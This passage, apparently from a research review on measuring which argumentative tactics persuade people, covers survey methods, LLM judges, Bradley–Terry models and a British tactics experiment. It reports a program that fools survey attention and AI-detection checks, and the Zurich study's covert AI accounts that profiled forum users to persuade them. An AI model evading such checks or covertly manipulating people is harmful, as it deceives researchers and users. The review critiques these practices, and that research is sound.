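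Ratings of persuasiveness have also differed from actual changes of opinion in experiments with AI systems. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined conversations in which 73 people reported a change of opinion. They most often rated the AI's messages as persuasive when it used their own stories, but they were most likely to shift after it raised questions about sources. One participant rated a message as persuasive and came away more attached to the original view. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. They then had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI system than a control group, yet they tended to rate the AI as more persuasive (5.21 on average, against 4.85). This experiment compares groups of people rather than arguments, so it does not give a hit rate, but it does show that an intervention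 can reduce actual persuasion while raising judged persuasiveness.

Errors in readers' judgements do the most damage to research on tactics when they are correlated with a tactic. If most readers think that expert citations ought to persuade people, for example, they will overrate every argument that has one. Errors partly cancel across a pool of arguments when different readers misjudge different arguments. Judged persuasiveness is good enough for narrowing a large pool. To conclude that a tactic changes minds, a researcher should compare readers' attitudes with those of a control group, or at least show that judgements of the same arguments predict attitudes, as judgements did in a second experiment by Blumenau and Lauderdale.

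### Predictions by campaign professionals

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who write political messages for a living can judge better than the public which ones persuade. The study used 172 messages about 21 issues, including marijuana and student debt, that advocacy groups and prominent politicians had used in voter guides and on social media. The researchers assigned 23,167 people at random to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They estimated each message's effect by comparing its readers' opinions with the control group's.

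The researchers then asked 1,524 professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict these effects, and collected more than 86,000 predictions. Both groups did barely better than chance. Members of the public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals did not do meaningfully better than the public, even though 91% of them said they were directly involved in developing messages. Neither long experience nor expertise on an issue made the professionals' predictions more accurate.

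The experiment collected 67,215 answers, fewer than 400 per message even counting the control group. The estimated effects are therefore noisy, which lowers the score that even a perfect forecaster could reach. The noise affects the professionals' and the public's scores alike, so it cannot explain why the professionals did no better.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* found a greater benefit from expertise. In the study, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks on Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects. This is weaker evidence about expertise than the study by Broockman and colleagues because it covers only seven messages on one subject.

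The public's failure to predict what persuades matters more for research on tactics than the professionals' failure does. People who are asked in a survey which argument would convince others are making a forecast, and 63,442 such forecasts by laypeople contained little information about what worked. Asking people about their own reactions is safer, though they can still favour arguments they already agree with.

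### Order, guessing and inattention

When two arguments appear side by side, some people favour the one on the left or the one they read first. Researchers can randomise the positions, so the preference helps each argument equally often, and can repeat a few pairs in reverse order to find people who contradict themselves. *Understanding Messaging Preferences to Inform Development of Mobile Goal-Directed Behavioral Interventions* did this with choices between motivational messages and excluded 58 of 354 US participants (16%) for conflicting answers.

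Order causes a different problem when the outcome is an attitude. A person who has read one argument for a sugar tax cannot forget it before reading the next, so their second answer reflects both arguments. The simplest solution is to show each person one argument per issue and use several issues, as Broockman and colleagues did.

Participants may also guess what a study is for. Someone who states a view on the sugar tax, reads an argument for it and then sees the same question again can easily work out what the researcher hopes to find. Some will then give the answer they think the researcher wants, while others will resist giving it. Asking for the first answer several days earlier, among questions on other subjects, makes the purpose less obvious, as does giving the control group an unrelated text so that both groups do similar work.

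Careless answers mostly make differences look smaller. If an argument wins 60% of careful choices but 10% of respondents click at random, it will win 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% overall. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, estimates that 5% to 10% of online survey data is junk, depending on the platform. Researchers can filter out some of it with attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. These checks should come before the argument, because if a long or irritating argument makes more people fail a later check, excluding them leaves groups that are no longer comparable.

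### Respondents who answer with AI

Attention checks work less well against language models. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse as a person would and makes typing errors. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One check told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

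This shows that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey from a link someone gives them, and programs that hold accounts on a survey platform without human help. The critics argue that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey from a link. To earn money on a platform, it would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour over time. One of the critics works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

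Estimates of how often bots answer surveys vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study by Prolific that examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can hire people for small online tasks, it flagged about 16% of 400. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure, which suggests that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific's detector had made no mistakes on 249 test surveys. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the detector.

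In another 2026 study, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, respondents on three platforms took tests designed to detect AI. About 2% of people known to be human failed, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. The choice of platform clearly matters, whichever estimate is more accurate.

Even a small share of AI respondents could mislead a study of tactics, because their choices are not random. Suppose people have no preference between arguments that cite experts and arguments that don't, while a language model chooses the argument that cites experts 80% of the time. If the model supplies 10% of the answers, arguments that cite experts will get 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% of the choices. In a large study, this would look like a small but statistically significant preference among people. AI respondents are especially hard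 to detect in paired choices, because a click has no wording that might reveal them.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers use language models as judges on purpose, because a model can compare thousands of pairs for a few dollars. Early results were encouraging. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, GPT-4 named the side that most voters had found more convincing in 60.5% of 833 online political debates, about as often as an individual voter matched the majority (60.7%). In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024), models explained why one argument was better than another, and people compared how persuasive the explanations were. GPT-4's rankings of the explanations came close to the human ones, though people agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance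 and 1 is perfect agreement.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that its model judge agreed with the majority of human judges on 72% of argument pairs, whereas two people agreed with each other on only 56%. This comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because a majority is easier to match than one person. A fairer comparison is with the 65% of people who, on an average pair, chose the argument that the majority preferred. A model can evidently predict which argument people will call persuasive about as well as a typical person can. Any doubt about whether people's judgements predict changes of mind also applies to the model's.

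Models have done worse when tested against actual changes of mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where only one reply in each pair had earned a delta for changing the original poster's view. The models played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right in 54% to 59% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

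Part of this failure may be unavoidable, because whether a stranger awards a delta depends on that person's mood, patience and knowledge. Human judges might also do badly. The bigger problem for research on tactics is that the models and the posters responded to different features. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to succeed with people (odds ratio 1.15) but less likely to with models (0.91). Confident wording helped with people and made no difference to models. A researcher who relied on model judges would therefore conclude that new content makes an argument less persuasive, the opposite of the result for people.

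Averaging the judgements of several models does not solve the problem. It can balance out differences between models, such as how lenient they are, but it would preserve the errors they share, and the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from a description of their demographics and personality. When the models also received the participant's initial view, their predictions of the final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, and five of the six had no significant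 bias in either direction. Without the initial view, the models failed to predict the final one.

The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing the participants had found them, which a judge of arguments has to do. The models were more consistent than the participants, who disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so a study with model judges could produce clear rankings that don't match human opinion.

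On this evidence, models available up to mid-2026 can help screen drafts and rehearse an analysis, but they cannot replace human readers for finding out what changes minds. A researcher who uses models as judges to save money should also have people respond to a random sample of the arguments, and check that each tactic's estimated effect is similar for human and model judges.

### Consent and the Zurich experiment

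Paid participants know that researchers are watching them, which may change how they respond. A team at the University of Zurich avoided this by testing AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView without telling its users. According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, its semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

The team assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had received deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout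 tournament.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies from the specially trained model 9%, and direct human replies 3%. The three AI conditions were randomly assigned, which supports comparing them, and the small gap between personalised and generic replies gives little sign that personal information helped. The comparison with humans is weaker, because it sets the best of 16 drafts against everything that people on the forum happened to write. The analysis also covers only 478 posts, since the team discarded those that were later deleted.

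A delta has advantages over a rating as a measure of persuasion, because people award it unprompted and on a subject they cared enough about to raise. The team could also partly defend the study's ethics. The posters had invited strangers to change their minds, a university ethics committee had approved the study, a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, and the team planned to inform the community afterwards.

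People who ask a forum for counter-arguments expect them from other people. They have not consented to a model inferring their ethnicity and politics in order to persuade them, and telling them afterwards comes too late for them to refuse. The concealment in the Zurich experiment was also unnecessary for learning which tactics work. Researchers can recruit adults who agree to read persuasive texts, some of them written by AI, and withhold only the hypothesis until the end. They lose some realism, but they can assign tactics at random and include a control group, which the Zurich experiment did not have.

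The experiment also affects later research that uses the forum as a source of human arguments. No user publicly voiced a suspicion that the accounts' comments came from AI, so a researcher who collects replies from those months cannot assume that people wrote all of them.

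## Estimating the strength of arguments and of listed tactics

Once people have compared arguments in pairs, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strengths of all the arguments together. The model accounts for the strength of each argument's opponents. Ranking arguments by the share of comparisons they won would place an argument too high if it happened to face weak opponents. Researchers can extend the model to estimate how strong a tactic is on average, and how much its strength varies from one argument to the next.

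### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each argument a positive number, α, for its ability to win comparisons. In the model, the odds of argument A beating argument B (A's expected wins for each loss) are α(A)/α(B). If A's number is 3 and B's is 2, the odds are 1.5, so A is expected to win three out of five comparisons with B.

Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. If an argument's strength is *s* = log α, then:

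log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = *s*(A) − *s*(B)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* that A beats B. Rearranging gives P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's strength minus B's. Two equally strong arguments each win half the time, and an argument stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time.

Suppose argument A beats argument B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats argument C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 in both cases, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A is 0.405 stronger than B and 0.811 stronger than C. The odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the model predicts that A would win 2.25/3.25 = 69% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. A study therefore doesn't have to test every possible pair.

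The predictions depend only on differences in strength between arguments. Adding 1 to every argument's strength would not change the predictions, so researchers usually fix one argument's strength, or the average strength, at zero.

Real results rarely fit together perfectly. Suppose people also compared A with C directly, and A won only 60 of 100 comparisons instead of 69. No three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the software calculates the strengths that would make the observed results most probable, which are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. The model then predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%.

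The predictions assume strong stochastic transitivity, a term used in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Under this assumption, if argument A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This can fail when readers have different tastes. For example, a third of readers might rank the arguments A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model would give all three arguments the same strength and wrongly predict that every comparison is even. Researchers can look for such failures by checking the model's predictions against the results for pairs that people did compare.

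Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Elo chess ratings are also based on it. Loewen, Rubenson and Spirling (2012) applied it to political arguments in *Testing the power of arguments in referendums*, using a survey experiment during a 2007 referendum on electoral reform in Ontario. They found a bias towards the status quo, and an argument's power varied with whether it mentioned fairness, local control over the choice of candidates or the role of parties.

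### Ties

People often find two arguments equally persuasive. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment, participants chose "about the same" in 28% of comparisons. The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each argument, but a model fitted this way cannot predict how often ties will occur.

In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed adding a threshold, η. A reader declares a winner only if one argument seems better than the other by more than η. If A is stronger than B by *d*, the probabilities are:

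- A wins: 1/(1 + e^(−(*d* − η)))
- B wins: 1/(1 + e^(*d* + η))
- Tie: whatever remains

If equally strong arguments tie 28% of the time, the threshold η is about 0.58. An argument that is 0.405 stronger than its opponent then wins 46% of the time, loses 27% and ties 27%. If η is zero, there are no ties and the model is the same as the original.

Blumenau and Lauderdale used a model of this form, but with a separate threshold for each argument in the pair. The two thresholds can differ in size, which allows for a general preference for whichever argument appears first. Another way to handle order is to add a position term to the log-odds. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a software package, does this for baseball, where playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35.

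Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two arguments' abilities. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) builds on it to compare texts on several features at once. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows, and a single number controls how common they are overall. When Ameli and colleagues analysed chatbot comparisons, both models misjudged the frequency of ties by more than 10%. They got a much better fit by letting that number vary between pairs. The same problem could arise with arguments if some tactics leave many readers indifferent.

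### From arguments to tactics

A researcher could estimate every argument's strength and then average the strengths for each tactic. Blumenau and Lauderdale instead did both in one step with a *multilevel model*, which has one equation for the comparisons and another for the strengths. In the second equation, an argument's strength is the sum of three terms:

strength = baseline for its issue and side + average for its tactic + remainder of its own

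The table applies this to three arguments about the sugar tax, with invented numbers.

| Argument | Baseline | Tactic average | Remainder | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the tax, cites an expert | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| For the tax, uses a metaphor | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Against the tax, cites an expert | 0 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

The *baseline* reflects how much people like one side of an issue. If most readers support a sugar tax, arguments for it will tend to beat arguments against it, regardless of the arguments' quality. When two arguments are on the same side, the baseline cancels out. For example, the first argument in the table is 0.70 stronger than the second, so it wins 67% of their comparisons, ignoring ties.

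A researcher wants to know the *tactic average*, the average strength of all arguments that use a tactic, whatever their issue or side. When the two arguments that cite experts are compared to each other, this term cancels out, so the comparison provides no direct information about whether citing experts works.

An argument's *remainder* is the part of its strength that its side and tactic don't explain. It might come from a vivid example or a clumsy phrase. The model assumes that the remainders within each tactic follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation, estimated separately for each tactic, measures how much the tactic's results depend on the particular argument.

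A model without remainders would make the estimate of a tactic's effect look more precise than it is, because it would treat repeated judgements of one argument as independent evidence. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* illustrates this with fights between lizards, in which a lizard's strength depends on features such as body size. Allowing for differences between lizards with the same measured features made the standard errors larger and more realistic.

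Comparisons can place two arguments on the same scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Blumenau and Lauderdale never asked anyone to compare an argument about the sugar tax with one about railways. Their model links the issues by assuming that the baseline for the "against" side of every issue is zero. This is reasonable for studying tactics because every tactic appears equally often on both sides of every issue, so no tactic seems stronger just because it was used more often for popular causes.

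### Why weakly measured arguments move towards the average

An argument that wins all of its first few comparisons is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. The basic model doesn't account for this luck. In the software guide's example of contests between lizards, one lizard has an estimated strength of 37, with a standard error of about 39 million. Such figures arise when a contestant has no losses, because raising its estimated strength always improves the fit, so the estimate has no upper limit.

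A multilevel model avoids this by combining an argument's own results with those of other arguments that use the same tactic, a procedure called *partial pooling*. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give the formula for a simple case. Let *y* be the strength measured from the argument's own comparisons and *SE* its standard error. Let *m* be the tactic's average and σ the standard deviation of strengths within the tactic. Leaving the baseline aside, the pooled estimate is:

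(*m*/σ² + *y*/*SE*²) / (1/σ² + 1/*SE*²)

This is an average of *m* and *y* that gives more weight to whichever is more informative about the argument. When two arguments are closely matched, the standard error after *n* comparisons is roughly 2/√*n*. The table shows two arguments with the same measured strength, for a tactic with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Comparisons | Standard error | Measured strength | Pooled estimate |
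|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

A true strength of 0.8 would be two standard deviations above this tactic's average, so few arguments are that strong. With only 11 comparisons, most of the difference is probably due to luck, but with 100, more of it is likely to reflect the argument's true strength. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's study, the average argument had 79 comparisons. If the standard deviation within the tactic were 0.3, the estimate for such an argument would keep about 64% of its measured distance from the tactic's average.

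Partial pooling also reduces errors when researchers compare many tactics. Fourteen tactics form 91 pairs, and if they all worked equally well, about five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Gelman and colleagues tested pooling in simulations based on an experiment on test coaching in eight schools, assuming small real differences between the schools. Without pooling, 7% of comparisons between schools were statistically significant, but only 63% of these identified the better school. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of these were correct.

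Pooling makes an exceptional argument look more ordinary than it is. It also works badly if a tactic combines two very different kinds of argument, because the average then describes neither kind.

### Fourteen tactics on twelve British issues

Blumenau and Lauderdale chose 12 issues on which British politicians and voters clearly disagreed but that were not the most prominent in national politics. The issues included a third runway at Heathrow airport, the legal restrictions on cannabis, fracking and the sugar tax. The researchers listed 14 tactics after reading parliamentary debates. For each tactic, they wrote or adapted one argument for and one against each policy, which gave 14 × 12 × 2 = 336 arguments. Most of their definitions of the tactics included a test that anyone could apply to an argument's wording. For example, an argument about a crisis had to contain the word "crisis", and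 an appeal to authority had to name an organisation with relevant expertise.

The polling company YouGov ran the experiment in June 2019 with 3,317 members of its UK panel. Each person saw a pair of arguments on each of four randomly chosen issues and said which was more persuasive, or that they were about the same. A quarter of the pairs contained two arguments for the policy, a quarter contained two against it, and half contained one of each. This produced 13,268 comparisons, with each argument appearing in about 79. The 28 arguments on each issue could form 378 pairs, and each pair was compared fewer than three times on average, so the study relied on a model to combine the comparisons.

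Each argument used only one tactic, so the experiment cannot show how tactics work together, which may matter. Among the ChangeMyView replies analysed in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, those that relied on credibility alone changed the poster's view 30.77% of the time, compared with 57.08% for those that combined credibility, emotion and logic. But the writers chose their own tactics, so the combined replies may also have been longer or better in other ways.

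### Which tactics ranked highest

The table lists the tactics from strongest to weakest, each with a paraphrase of its argument for the sugar tax. The last column gives the model's probability that appeals to authority are stronger on average than the tactic in that row.

| Tactic | Argument for a sugar tax | Probability that authority is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Public Health England expects higher prices to reduce sugar consumption. | – |
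| Costs and benefits | A 20% tax would raise about £1 billion for services facing cuts. | 0.83 |
| National greatness | The UK would become a model for other countries. | 0.80 |
| Side effects | The government would spend less on treating obesity. | 0.86 |
| Crisis | The tax would help with the obesity crisis. | 0.86 |
| Fairness | All children would have a fair chance of a healthy life. | 0.81 |
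| Country comparison | Similar taxes changed people's habits in Mexico and France. | 0.83 |
| Morality | Ignoring the dangers of sugar would be a moral failure. | 0.87 |
| Common sense | It is common sense that people would consume less sugar. | 0.91 |
| History | Government action has changed people's behaviour before. | 0.98 |
| Populism | Business elites would pay for the obesity they encouraged. | 0.99 |
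| Public opinion | Polls suggest that most people support the tax. | 0.98 |
| Metaphor | Big sugar has its hand on the Government's throat. | 1.00 |
| Ad hominem | Confectionery companies are spending millions to stop the tax. | 1.00 |

Ad hominem arguments, which attack opponents' motives or character, were almost certainly the weakest on average, and metaphors the second weakest.

The top of the ranking is much less certain. The probability that appeals to authority were the strongest of the 14 tactics was 0.53, far above the 0.07 expected if nothing were known about the tactics, but this leaves an almost even chance that another tactic was stronger. The next seven tactics are practically impossible to rank. For example, the probability that arguments about costs and benefits were stronger than appeals to fairness was only 0.55. When the tactics were ranked by a simple count of comparisons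 won, authority was again first and metaphor and ad hominem were again last, but fairness was second and costs and benefits fifth. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that citing an expert body is better than insulting an opponent, but not that mentioning costs is better than mentioning fairness.

Blumenau and Lauderdale had raised the concern that voters might prefer bombast to information, and they found the ranking somewhat reassuring. Appeals to authority may have succeeded because of the information they contain rather than the name of the expert body. The researchers also caution that they, or the politicians whose words they adapted, may be bad at ad hominem attacks, and that metaphors may work better in speech than in writing.

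### Differences between arguments that use the same tactic

Arguments that used the same tactic varied in strength much more than the tactics' averages did. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the study. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest when they supported a sugar tax or public ownership of the railways, and among the weakest when they supported wider surveillance powers or closing large shops on Boxing Day. Appeals to national greatness worked well against fracking but badly against expanding Heathrow. Metaphors, and arguments about crises and side effects, varied less.

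A tactic's average strength is a weak guide to the strength of any one argument that uses it. Suppose one tactic is 0.2 stronger than another on average, and the strengths of arguments using each tactic have a standard deviation of 0.3. If a researcher picks one argument of each kind at random, the one with the better tactic will be stronger only 68% of the time.

Part of the variation may come from how well a tactic suits an issue. There was evidence from Mexico and France that a sugar tax changes behaviour, whereas the argument about Boxing Day rested only on the point that other countries manage without Boxing Day sales. But the study had just one argument for each combination of tactic, issue and side, so a strong result could be due either to the issue or to that argument's wording. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore compared the arguments for and against each policy that used the same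 tactic, and found that their strengths correlated at 0.44 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.60). If a tactic worked well for one side of an issue, it tended to work well for the other side too, which suggests a real fit between tactics and issues. However, the equation they give for this type of analysis has no separate term for tactic averages, so some of the correlation may reflect tactics that are weak on every issue, such as ad hominem attacks. To separate the effect of the issue from that of the wording, a study would need several arguments for each combination, which language models can now supply.

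Different groups of readers tended to agree on which arguments were stronger. The strengths of arguments correlated at 0.97 between people who paid a lot of attention to politics and people who paid little, at 0.94 between people with and without degrees, and at 0.66 between people aged 18 to 34 and people aged 55 or over. The correlation was lowest, at 0.46, between Conservative and Labour voters. The sample was too small to show whether particular tactics worked better on particular groups.

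Other research has found similar inconsistency. In their review of message variations, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a *prediction interval* for each of 30 choices, such as whether to use a metaphor. A prediction interval shows where the effect in the next study will probably fall, rather than where the average effect probably lies, which is what a confidence interval shows. Twenty-eight of the 30 intervals included both positive and negative effects, so the choice that was better on average could easily be worse in the next study. Even for particular audiences or kinds of message, 90 of 93 prediction intervals included both.

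The table gives their results for three choices related to tactics in the British study. The figures are differences in persuasiveness, converted here from correlations to standard deviations.

| Choice | Studies | Average effect | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor instead of literal wording | 91 | 0.14 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| Naming information sources instead of omitting them | 13 | 0.14 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
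| Positive instead of negative political advertising | 27 | −0.02 | −0.93 to 0.89 |

The result for metaphors is compatible with that of Blumenau and Lauderdale, who ranked them second from last, because the comparisons were different. The studies in the review compared a metaphor with literal wording, while the British respondents compared a metaphor with an expert's forecast, an estimate of costs or some other argument. A metaphor may improve a message slightly and still be a poor substitute for evidence. Anyone who claims that a tactic works should therefore always state what it was compared with.

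### Length, tone and other checks

The arguments differed in more than their tactics, so Blumenau and Lauderdale added seven features to the equation for an argument's strength. These were its length, readability, positive words, negative words, emotional language, factual language, and whether it came from a parliamentary debate or from the researchers. Longer arguments seemed more persuasive, but no other feature had a clear effect. The evidence that readable and emotional arguments did better was weak. The researchers' own arguments were neither more nor less persuasive than the politicians'.

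Including these features slightly reduced the differences between tactics, because ad hominem arguments and metaphors were somewhat shorter than average, but the ranking hardly changed. Length and tone therefore do not explain why these two tactics did badly. However, this check covers only features that the researchers measured, mostly with simple counts, such as the share of an argument's words that appear in a list of positive words. These measures would not detect whether an argument made a specific prediction. Adjusting for unmeasured features requires other methods.

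To check the model, the researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary regression that scored a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and ignored the strength of the opponent. The two methods' estimates correlated at 0.997 for tactics, because random assignment gave every tactic a similar mix of opponents. The correlation was lower for single arguments, at 0.84, because each had few comparisons and the multilevel model pulled the noisier estimates towards their averages. The researchers also shuffled the responses at random 500 times. The strengths estimated from the real responses varied more than those from the shuffled data, so the differences between arguments were not just noise.

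Researchers can learn more from each respondent by showing two arguments on the same side of an issue, even if they want to know how an argument performs against the other side. In one of these analyses, strengths estimated from same-side pairs correlated at 0.82 with strengths estimated from opposing pairs, but they varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.47 rather than 0.33. Ignoring ties, an argument one standard deviation stronger than its opponent would win 62% of same-side comparisons and 58% of opposing ones. When the arguments disagree, some people probably just choose the one they agree with.

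### Testing strong and weak arguments on new readers

All these results concern how persuasive people judged the arguments to be, which can differ from how much the arguments change people's attitudes. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore ran a second experiment with YouGov in February 2020, eight months after the first and with a general election in between. It had 6,600 new respondents, who each answered questions on two of the 12 issues.

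For each side of each issue, the researchers took the three strongest and the three weakest arguments from the first experiment and joined them into short paragraphs. In one condition, respondents read a paragraph of strong arguments for the policy and a paragraph of weak arguments against it. In the other, they read weak arguments for it and strong arguments against it. To check whether longer paragraphs were more persuasive, the researchers randomly used either two or three arguments in each. Respondents then said whether they were for the policy, against it or not sure.

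On all 12 issues, estimated support was higher among people who had read the strong arguments for the policy. The largest difference was 19 percentage points, on the sugar tax (95% interval 13 to 24), counting "not sure" as half support. The difference also exceeded 10 points for closing shops on Boxing Day, quotas for women on company boards, cannabis, public ownership of the railways and fracking. Some of the smaller differences were not statistically significant. In a multilevel analysis, the average difference was about 7 points, and the number of words or arguments had no significant effect.

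Issues where the strong arguments had beaten the weak ones by a wider margin in the first experiment also tended to show larger differences in support (*t* = 4.4 across the 12 issues). So for these arguments, people's judgements of persuasiveness helped predict which ones would move other people's opinions.

The experiment did not test any tactic, because the paragraphs combined several tactics and the researchers chose the arguments for their estimated strength. Strong paragraphs probably contained more appeals to authority than weak ones, since a tactic's average is part of an argument's estimated strength. But they also contained the arguments that most exceeded their tactic's average, which could account for all 19 points. A test of appeals to authority would have to use arguments that nobody had selected for their success.

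The design also made the contrast as large as possible. It compared the strongest and weakest arguments in the pool, so it shows little about whether judgements can separate two middling arguments. It also changed both paragraphs at once. According to the multilevel analysis, replacing weak arguments with strong ones on only one side would have moved support by about 3.5 points on average. Because the arguments appeared in groups, the results cannot show whether each one contributed or whether readers responded mainly to the best argument in a paragraph.

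Every respondent read arguments, so there was no control group to show how people would have answered without them. The 19 points are the difference between two mixtures of arguments. Strong arguments may have raised support for the sugar tax in one condition, reduced it in the other, or both. Respondents also stated their position only once, just after reading, and the effect may have faded within days. Blumenau and Lauderdale suggest following the same people over a longer period to find out.

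## Labelling arguments with a fixed list of tactics

Blumenau and Lauderdale knew which tactic each of their arguments used because they had chosen it. Researchers who study forum posts, speeches or freely generated arguments have to identify the tactics from the text. Their list of tactics and their method of applying it both affect what they find.

### How the list shapes the finding

The table shows how five lists might describe one argument: "Public Health England expects that higher prices on sugary products would reduce the amount of sugar people eat." The third list comes from *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The fourth comes from a collection of debates in which annotators marked faults that made arguments less persuasive. The fifth is a set of propaganda techniques that Labruna,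 Modzelewski and colleagues applied to online debates in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026). The labels in the last column are illustrative.

| List | Categories | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Cialdini's principles | Reciprocity, consistency, social proof, liking, authority, scarcity | Authority |
| Aristotle's appeals | Credibility, reasoning, emotion | Credibility |
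| Rhetorical strategies | Causal, empirical, emotional, moral | Causal and empirical |
| Faults in quality | Poor grammar, lack of objectivity, inadequate support, unclear assertion, unclear justification | Inadequate support |
| Propaganda techniques | Attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call to act, manipulative wording | Justification |

Suppose arguments like this one usually win. A researcher using Cialdini's list would conclude that authority persuades, and might advise campaigners to name an expert. One using the list of rhetorical strategies might advise them to predict consequences, and one using the last list would report that a propaganda technique had worked. Cialdini's list has no category for predictions, so a researcher using it could not discover that the prediction was what mattered.

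Lists of faults and other scales of argument quality judge an argument as well as describe it. An annotator who finds an argument convincing is therefore less likely to call its support inadequate. A finding that well-supported arguments persuade people may then show little beyond the fact that people are persuaded by arguments they find good.

Categories can also overlap. *Persuasion Index* groups its 55 features into 15 dimensions, and the phrase "according to" counts towards three of them: evidence, authority and propaganda. Changing "Public Health England expects" to "According to Public Health England" would therefore raise an argument's score on all three. If such arguments did well, a researcher could credit evidence, authority or propaganda.

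### Labelling with a language model

Ji and colleagues had language models debate 146 controversial topics, with instructions to use or avoid one of the four rhetorical strategies. This produced 11,420 arguments, averaging 63 words each. GPT-4o then rated each argument five times for each strategy. Collecting these 228,400 ratings from people would have been very expensive.

The first step is to define each tactic. Ji and colleagues defined an empirical argument as one that relies on evidence such as statistics, examples, anecdotes or citations, so a personal story can be empirical. But when they later tested their system on appeals for charity, they used personal stories as examples of the emotional strategy. Readers of their results need to know these details, because "empirical" could suggest statistics alone.

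The second step is to give the model examples. The prompt contained two for each strategy, and the researchers used an example only if three people had independently given it the same label. Such examples make the category clear but don't help much with borderline cases.

The next step is to choose a scale. GPT-4o rated each strategy from 1 (definitely not used) to 5 (definitely used) five times, each time in the role of a different person whose age, sex, race, education and politics the researchers had drawn from US population statistics. They averaged the five ratings and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 average 4, which becomes (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

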